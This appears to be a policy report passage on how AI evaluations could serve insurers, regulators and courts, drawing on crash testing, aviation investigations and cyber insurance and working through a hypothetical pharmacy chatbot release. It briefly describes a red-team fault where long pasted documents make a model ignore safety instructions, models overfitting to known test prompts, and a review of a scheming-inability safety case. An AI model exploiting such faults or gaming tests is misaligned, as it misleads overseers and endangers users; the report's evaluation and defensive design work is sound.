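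Choosing a comparison is also difficult in AI, because the search engine used in most uplift studies may not be the alternative that matters to an insurer or a court. If the insurer and the regulator said which comparisons they needed before the study began, the developer could add a comparison group for each. A court can't make such a request, because nobody has sued yet.

Joint advice on each model would also take too long. NICE's standard procedure takes 18 weeks, about twice the time between model releases at the leading laboratories. The users of AI tests would do better to agree on a study design that developers can reuse for several models.

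### Cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published crash-test results for consumers since the late 1970s. Insurers fund their own tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), founded in 1959. NHTSA wants to inform buyers and reduce deaths, while insurers also want fewer and cheaper claims. Neither has to rely on the other's tests, and both publish their ratings.

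In NHTSA's frontal test, the full width of the car hits a rigid barrier at 35 miles per hour, which puts great demands on the seat belts and airbags. In 1995, the insurers' institute began rating cars on a 40-mile-per-hour crash in which only 40% of the front hits the barrier, so one side of the structure has to absorb the energy. In 2012, it added a test that involves only 25% of the front. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars it tested this way earned one of the top two ratings. A second tester with a different method found a weakness that the older tests had missed.

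Manufacturers then improved their cars, but sometimes only on the driver's side, where the new test struck them. In 2016, the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one performed well enough for a good rating. An AI model trained on known test prompts can likewise improve only on those prompts, which is a reason to keep some test cases secret or change them without notice.

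Researchers have checked crash ratings against deaths. Charles Kahane's 1994 study for NHTSA examined head-on collisions between cars with good and poor scores in the government's test. Drivers of the better-scoring cars had a 20–25% lower risk of death, after adjusting for the cars' weight. Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of the insurers' institute studied its side-impact ratings in 2011. When another vehicle struck the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. Teoh and Lund adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, but careful drivers may still have preferred safer cars. The two studies covered different kinds of crashes, so their percentages don't show that the insurers' test is better.

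A car with a low risk of death in a crash can still have high claims, because claims also depend on how often it crashes and what the repairs cost. Antilock brakes worked very well on test tracks. But when the Highway Loss Data Institute, the insurers' data organization, compared otherwise similar cars with and without them in the mid-1990s, it found no difference in the frequency or cost of claims for crash damage. An AI safeguard that works well in a laboratory could likewise make no difference to an insurer's costs.

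Trout and colleagues want insurers to support an AI research body modeled on IIHS. Such a body could give insurers tests that developers did not choose. A crash test of one car is good evidence about thousands of others built to the same design, but a rating of an AI model would be much weaker evidence about the businesses that use it, because each sets the model up differently.

### Aviation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US air accidents to prevent more of them. Its final report gives a probable cause, which would help an injured passenger's lawyer argue a case. But federal law bars any part of the report from being used as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident, a rule that dates from 1938.

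The rule bars the board's conclusions as evidence but leaves most of the facts available. Under the board's regulations, the ban doesn't cover its investigators' factual reports, which can include measurements of the wreckage, maintenance records and flight data. Investigators may testify about facts they observed, but only in writing or in a deposition, and they may not give opinions. The passenger can hire an expert who studies the same facts and reaches the same conclusion as the board, but the expert can't tell the jury that the board agrees.

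Cockpit voice recordings have stricter protection. A court can order a party to hand over a recording if the public transcript isn't enough for a fair trial, but must then restrict who hears it. The board lets airlines and manufacturers contribute technical staff to its investigations because they understand the aircraft, but it bars people who represent insurers or claimants. This gives the companies, but not the passenger, an early view of the evidence.

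Nobody has measured how much the ban on using reports has improved safety. The ban applies to every accident the board investigates, so there is no comparison group. The argument for the ban is that people speak more freely to an investigator who isn't deciding who should pay. That is plausible, but witnesses know that the facts they provide can still be used in court.

A separate program protects pilots, controllers and others who report their own mistakes. They write to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, may not use these reports to punish the sender unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the regulator learns of a violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty, provided the person reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no violation in the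 previous five years.

The protection from penalties doesn't guarantee that reports stay secret in a lawsuit. Airlines run similar reporting programs with the regulator, and federal courts have disagreed about whether to protect those reports from disclosure. In a case over a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, one court gave them limited protection. In a case over a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, another refused to protect them.

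The NASA reports are useful for finding hazards but not for pricing them. If 200 pilots report a confusing runway sign, the airport should probably replace it. But an insurer can't tell from those reports how often pilots misread the sign, because most who did may never have reported it. Voluntary reports to the AI incident database that CSIS and Trout and colleagues want to model on NASA's system would have the same weakness. Anonymity would also be harder to achieve. A report about the sign might have come from any of thousands of pilots, but the technical details of a failure in a frontier model could easily identify the developer.

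Separating facts from conclusions would suit AI incidents better than the secrecy around privileged data-breach reports. In the pharmacy example, an investigator could publish the model version, the chat logs and the number of wrong doses, while a rule kept the investigator's opinion about the cause from the jury. Facts would be harder to separate from conclusions than they are for wreckage. For example, a finding that the model gave a dangerous answer in 50 of 10,000 tests depends on someone's judgment about which answers were dangerous.

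### Cyber insurance

Before it sells a policy, a cyber insurer wants to know which customers criminals are likely to hack. Insurers have relied on questionnaires about security, and some now also scan customers' systems from the internet. Both methods predict losses to some degree.

In 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' answers to its security questionnaire with their claims. Customers that reported hardening their systems (removing unneeded features and unsafe settings) were about 5.6 times less likely to have a cyber incident than customers that didn't. The ratio was about 2.2 for fixing severe software flaws within a week and only 1.4 for multifactor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. These are associations, and a company that hardens its computers probably does many other things well.

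A question also becomes less useful once every applicant knows the right answer. If 98% of applicants report using multifactor authentication, the question can only distinguish the other 2%. Some answers will also be wrong. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy, alleging that the customer had said it used multifactor authentication widely when it used it only to protect its firewall. Travelers discovered the problem only after a ransomware attack. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

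Outside scans don't depend on the customer's honesty. Yang Liu and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), used 258 features measurable from outside an organization's network, such as badly configured servers and signs of malicious traffic. Their method identified 90% of the organizations that later had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The incidents came from public reports, so the study did not test whether the method predicts insurance claims.

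Even this accuracy leaves an insurer with many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 businesses will have an incident next year. The scan flags 90 of them and 990 of the others, so only 90 of the 1,080 flagged businesses, or about 8%, will have one. An insurer that refused them all would turn away 11 businesses that won't have an incident for every one that will. It would do better to use the scan to set prices, because the unflagged businesses have a risk of only about 0.1%.

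Claims data support some simpler signals of risk. The cyber insurer Coalition reported that in 2023, customers that exposed a common remote-access service to the internet were about 2.5 times as likely to make a claim as those that did not. Coalition sells its scanning along with its insurance, so it has an interest in the result, but it also pays when its predictions are wrong.

CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and says the market never developed a way to verify customers' security. That overstates the problem if outside scans count as verification, but scans reveal only part of a company's defenses and even less of its AI. An insurer can find an exposed server without the customer's help, but it can't tell from outside whether a payment agent needs human approval or which drug database a chatbot consults. This limit is the strongest argument for IVOs from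 cyber insurance.

### What AI lacks

| Industry | Stable product | Outcome data | Rules on later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The drug stays the same for years | Trials record outcomes, but rare diseases provide few patients | Regulators and payers decide separately |
| Cars | A design usually stays on sale for several years | About 40,000 US road deaths a year, and many more claims | Anyone can use the published ratings |
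| Aviation | Regulators control changes to aircraft | Few crashes but many incident reports | Courts can use the facts but not the board's conclusions |
| Cyber insurance | Software and attacks keep changing | Many claims, mostly in insurers' private files | Companies often withhold breach reports |
| AI | Providers may replace models within months | Few claims so far | Rules vary by state and cover only some evidence |

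AI systems change in ability as well as in version. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold in a year, so an agent may be doing quite different work when its insurer renews the policy.

Fast replacement also leaves little outcome data on each version, because the claims are divided among many. Suppose one version of the pharmacy chatbot causes a claim in one chat in 10,000 and the next causes twice as many. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an insurer needs about 68 claims across the two versions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That takes roughly 227,000 chats on each version. The pharmacy chain has only about 8,300 chats in two months, so it would have to pool its data with 26 other chains of the same size. Even then, the claims might arrive after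 the provider had withdrawn both versions.

Few car models have enough fatal crashes to study alone, so Teoh and Lund grouped many models by their rating, which checked the test more than any particular car. AI insurers could likewise group all the chatbot versions that passed a dosing test and compare their claims with those of versions that failed. The test would have to stay roughly the same for several years, which is difficult when chatbots learn its questions or all begin to pass. Insurers would also need some customers to keep using versions that failed, and few should want to.

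Governments can more easily supply rules on later use, since these don't depend on how fast the technology changes. Connecticut and California have decided how verifications and audits may count in some lawsuits, but neither state's rule keeps an AI incident investigator's conclusions out of a lawsuit, as federal law does for an air-accident report. Copying the aviation rule could leave the pharmacy customer with less evidence than an air passenger has. The passenger can't use the board's conclusions, but she can give the factual record to her own expert. The pharmacy customer may have no such record, because the developer holds the logs and may have retired the model. Keeping an investigator's conclusions from her jury would be fair only if the same law gave her expert the logs and supervised access to the version that answered her.

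## One program worked through for a single model release

Suppose a developer plans to release a frontier model in March, and the pharmacy chain plans to use that model for its chatbot. The program below tests the model for the developer, its regulator, the chain's insurer and any court that later hears a claim. It combines published proposals with invented figures, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

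### The shared record

The program starts with a shared record of what evaluators tested, how they tested it and what happened. Someone could later replace a file in the record, so the evaluator calculates a hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes.

| Entry | What the evaluator saves | What goes wrong without it |
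|---|---|---|
| Model version | A hash of the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the release name | Nobody can prove which model passed |
| Settings | Standing instructions, tools, temperature and software versions | A repeat gives a different failure rate and nobody knows why |
| Safeguards | Which filters and monitors were on | Readers mistake a score for the bare model for a score for the product |
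| Sampling frame | The source of the cases and each one's chance of selection | An insurer can't reweight the results for its customer |
| Raw outputs | Every prompt and reply, including abandoned runs | Nobody can recount failures under another definition |
| Scoring rules | The rubric, the grader's version and the treatment of refusals | One set of answers can yield several scores |
| Checks on graders | Human marks for a sample, with missed harms and false alarms counted separately | The failure rate may be mostly grading error |
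| Deviations from plan | Dated changes, with reasons | An exploratory search can pass for a confirmatory test |
| Custody log | Who read, copied or changed each file, and when | Either side in a lawsuit can allege tampering |

*VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes software for controlling companies' AI agents, gives a similar list for a reproducible run, adding random seeds and a hardware description. Singh and colleagues would also record the risks that the test left out. For example, if every prompt was in English, the record should list other languages as untested.

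The custody log has to be secure against the developer as well as outsiders. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log that accepts new entries but exposes any later change or deletion. A simple way to build one is to put a hash of each entry into the next. If someone deletes Tuesday's entry, the hash in Wednesday's no longer matches anything. The developer could still rebuild the whole chain, so an outsider should hold a copy of the latest hash. Even then, the log can't prove that an entry was true when written.

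Hashes can also help show that the developer sells the model it tested. In the design proposed by *Attestable Audits* (2025), the test runs inside a sealed part of a computer that keeps the weights and the questions secret, and the result includes hashes of the weights and the test code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged that the technology for matching tested and deployed models was one to four years from being ready for production. This program therefore has an outside custodian compare the hashes, which works only if the developer lets the custodian see the files its servers run.

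### Reporting standards and the safety case

Such a complete record would be unusual. *Evaluation Cards* examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so an insurer can rarely check a developer's figure against a second score. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

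The program organizes its record by the five stages in *Evaluation Cards*: design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. For chemical and biological tests, it also follows *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard meant to help developers weigh openness against the risk that published details will aid an attacker.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) would require developers to state and defend the assumptions that connect scores to safety. Developers assume that they have considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails the practice tasks would also fail the real ones, and that testers brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators stop development if the developer can't justify these assumptions. This rule is severe because they also think many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified. But listing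 the assumptions takes little work and shows a regulator or an opposing expert where to look for weaknesses.

The safety case then connects the record to the release decision. Its main claim might be that selling this model with these safeguards will not give a novice meaningful help in making a poison. A supporting claim is that the safeguards fail in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. The case cites the evidence for each claim and the known reasons the claim might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters.

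The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers mostly use safety cases to justify a finished model. Aircraft safety depends on decisions engineers make throughout development, not just on successful test flights. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, worries that writing a safety case puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe".

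A review of a real safety case gives these critics some support. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that the argument did not define severe harm, and they could not tell whether it had played any part in the release decision. The argument also assumed that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do such harm. The reviewers pointed out that a faulty software update from CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 without any stealth.

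One argument for safety cases is that outsiders could find these gaps only because DeepMind had written its argument down and published it. Buhl and colleagues, quoted in the same survey of experts as Greenblatt, say that a written case also makes it easier to see how new evidence affects the safety of the whole system. Feakins and colleagues also want to keep the method. They want developers to start the case early and maintain it until they retire the system.

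That remedy is sound but hard to carry out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that developers lack common standards and reliable automation for keeping a case current. The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, which is slow for developers that release models so often. In this program, the developer starts the safety case during training, outsiders try to refute it, and nobody treats it as evidence in its own right.

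The person who approves the release also has to understand the case, which is less certain when an AI writes the documents and the deadline is close. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would follow from a change. The team has designed tests of this ability but has not yet tried them.

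### Four parts drawn from the record

| Part | Owner | Approximate runs | First reader | Later readers | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | The developer's red team, with outside testers | 100,000, plus weeks of expert work | The engineers who repair faults | The regulator and a court's experts | Five years after the model's last use |
| Confirmatory test | An outside evaluator that the developer did not choose | 95,000 | The executive who decides on release | The regulator, the insurer and a court | Ten years after the model's last use |
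| Reliability test | An evaluator that insurers and customers pay | 10,000 for each line of business | The insurer | The customer and a court | Five years after the last policy based on it |
| Preserved copy | An outside custodian | 200 at the start and 200 a year | The custodian | Incident investigators and a court's experts | Ten years after the model's last use, or longer during a lawsuit |

The search makes 5,000 attempts at each of 20 kinds of harm, so it is very likely to expose a fault that appears once in 1,000 independent attempts.

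The confirmatory test checks the claim that the safeguards fail in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. The simplest version requires 30,000 runs without a failure, but even safeguards that fail once in 100,000 attempts would not pass it 26% of the time. Allowing one failure lowers that chance to 8% and raises the number of runs to about 47,000. If the automated grader catches only 90% of harmful answers, the test needs 53,000 runs. The evaluator also makes nine variants of each scenario to save writing time. If the correlation between the variants' results is 0.1, the test needs about 95,000 runs, based on about 10,500 scenarios. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, people have to read about 1,900 of them.

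The reliability test uses the pharmacy chain's existing chats. Questions about doses make up a tenth of the chats but cause most of the harm, so the evaluator draws half the sample from them. Suppose the model answers 45 of these 5,000 questions wrongly, and 5 of the other 5,000. The raw error rate is 0.5%, but the chain should expect

0.1 × 0.9% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.18%.

An insurer that used the raw figure would overestimate the number of errors almost threefold.

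The preserved copy includes the weights, the safeguards and everything needed to run them. Every year the custodian checks that the copy still works. The exact wording of its answers will vary, so the custodian compares its failure rate with the original rate.

These retention periods go beyond the legal rules, which mainly concern documents. New York, like California, requires developers to keep the unredacted version of what they publish for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers keep earlier versions of their model documentation for at least ten years after release, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. New York's law, as signed before its 2026 amendment, required test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, according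 to the National Law Review. None of these rules clearly requires a developer to keep a working copy of an old model.

### A serious fault a week before launch

The red team finds a new fault seven days before launch, after the model has already passed the confirmatory test. If a user first pastes in a very long document, the model stops following its safety instructions. In 60 of 200 fresh attempts of this kind, it helps to make a poison. A pharmacy customer could trigger the same fault by accident if she pasted in her medical records before asking about a dose.

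The testers save the prompts, replies and settings before anyone changes the model. They then use the safety case to see which claims the fault affects. The 95,000 confirmatory runs all used short requests. They are still good evidence about short requests, but the developer's claim covered every request, so it no longer holds.

The developer can retrain the model or use ordinary software to limit the length of each conversation, which puts the fault out of reach.

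| Evidence | After a limit on length | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests without safeguards | Still hold, since the weights are the same | Repeat |
| Adversarial search | Continue, looking for ways around the limit | Try every old attack, then search again |
| Confirmatory test | Holds for conversations within the limit | Repeat with new scenarios |
| Reliability test | Drop the long chats and reweight the rest | Repeat |
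| Preserved copy | Add the limit to the saved settings | Save the new version |

Retraining and retesting would take more than a week, mainly because writing new scenarios is slow. The computing is quick. If each run takes ten seconds and 100 run at once, all 95,000 take less than three hours. Suppose the evaluator can write 530 new scenarios in five days and makes 100 variants of each. At the same correlation, those 53,000 runs provide only as much evidence as about 4,900 independent ones. Under the rules of the original test, they could support a claim of about one failure in 900 attempts, far short of one in 10,000.

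The developer should therefore launch with the limit or postpone. Postponing is probably wiser, because finding such a serious fault this late suggests that the developer has not searched long enough. The fault would still matter to the regulator during a delay, since the developer's own staff may already be using the model. Davis Polk notes that New York will require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

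If the developer chooses the limit, the insurer needs little new testing. If 400 of the 10,000 sampled chats were too long, the insurer can drop them and reweight the other 9,600. But the chain loses a feature that some of its customers used.

To repair the fault, the engineers have to study the prompts that exposed it. Those prompts can then no longer provide the reliable test of the repair that the regulator needs, so the evaluator has to write new ones for the confirmatory test.

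Retraining would create another conflict, over the abandoned version. A regulator worried about theft would want the developer to delete it, while a future plaintiff might want to examine it. The regulator should usually prevail, because no customer ever used that version. But the version's logs should stay in the record, since they show what the developer knew and when.

### An update and an injury three months later

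The developer launches version 1.0 in March with the length limit. In June it releases version 1.1 and moves customers to it over a week. On the fourth day, the chatbot tells a customer to take the wrong dose, and she is in hospital that night. She complains to the pharmacy chain two days later.

The first job is to save the evidence that will disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence in that order. The contents of the chip's memory may last only moments. The full text that the model received, including its instructions and anything it looked up, usually disappears when the request ends unless someone logged it. Databases change as people edit them. The weights last much longer, but usually only the developer has them.

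The chain therefore immediately saves the chat log, its instructions to the model and a copy of its drug database. The developer stops any deletion of either model version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators get the model version and software environment used in the incident, and that developers log what changed between versions.

Next, the investigators have to establish which version answered the customer, since both were in use that day. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a timestamped, independently verifiable link between a reply and the exact model, settings and documents used to produce it. They say the field still lacks this capability. Without it, the customer has to take the developer's word for which version she used.

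The investigators can then run her conversation again. *VeriWeave Govern* distinguishes re-execution, which tests the current system on saved inputs, from historical replay, which reconstructs the decision under the version and rules in force at the time. The court needs a historical replay, while an insurer deciding whether to renew the policy is more interested in the current system.

Suppose the custodian runs the conversation 200 times on each version. Version 1.1 gives the wrong dose 24 times and version 1.0 gives it twice. If the developer's expert ran version 1.1 only ten times, the expert would have a 28% chance of seeing no errors, so a few clean replays prove very little. The relative risk is 12, which gives a 92% probability that the wrong answer was due to the update, with a 95% interval from 65% to 98%. The comparison helps the customer argue that a safer design was available.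 She still has to show that she followed the advice and that the dose injured her.

The custodian repeats the replay with a corrected drug database. If the errors continue at about the same rate, the outdated data probably did not cause them, which matters to the chain and its insurer.

The March tests are still good evidence about version 1.0 and about what the developer knew at launch, but they can't show that version 1.1 was safe. So the court will look closely at what the developer tested before the update. Developers often run a regression test, which checks whether a change has made a system worse. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* gives the example of a sudden 20-point drop in a score, which such a test should catch easily.

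A small regression test can miss a change that matters to an insurer. Suppose the update doubled the error rate on dose questions from 0.9% to 1.8%, and the developer checked 500 of them. The developer should expect about nine wrong answers instead of four or five. Even if it knew the old rate exactly, it would detect the increase only a little over half the time. Rerunning all 5,000 dose questions from the reliability test would almost certainly reveal the increase, with about 90 wrong answers instead of 45.

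The developer has to repeat the confirmatory test with new scenarios before it can make its original claim for version 1.1. It can start the new adversarial search with the old attacks. The evaluator can reuse the customer chats for the reliability test, unless customers have started asking different questions. A regulator has grounds to ask for these results, because the safety chapter reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle".

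The insurer would prefer a full retest before every update, since it based its price on version 1.0. That is reasonable for an update that adds features. If an update fixes a dangerous security flaw, waiting for the retest would leave every user exposed, so the developer should install it before the retest, even if the insurer has to cover an untested version for a while.

The customer also benefits from complete chat logs, which other users may not want anyone to keep. In the *New York Times* lawsuit, as Cen and colleagues recount, the court ordered OpenAI to retain its output logs even for chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Suppose the pharmacy chain deletes the text of ordinary chats after 90 days and keeps only their hashes. This customer complained within the 90 days. Someone who discovered her injury after four months could use the hash to prove that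 an exact copy she had saved was genuine, but without a saved copy, nobody could recover the text.

Her expert will probably ask for the test questions too. The judge can refuse to release the poison scenarios, which are irrelevant to her claim, but the expert needs the dose questions to check the developer's error rate. If those questions leak, the insurer will have to replace them and will no longer be able to compare old and new versions.
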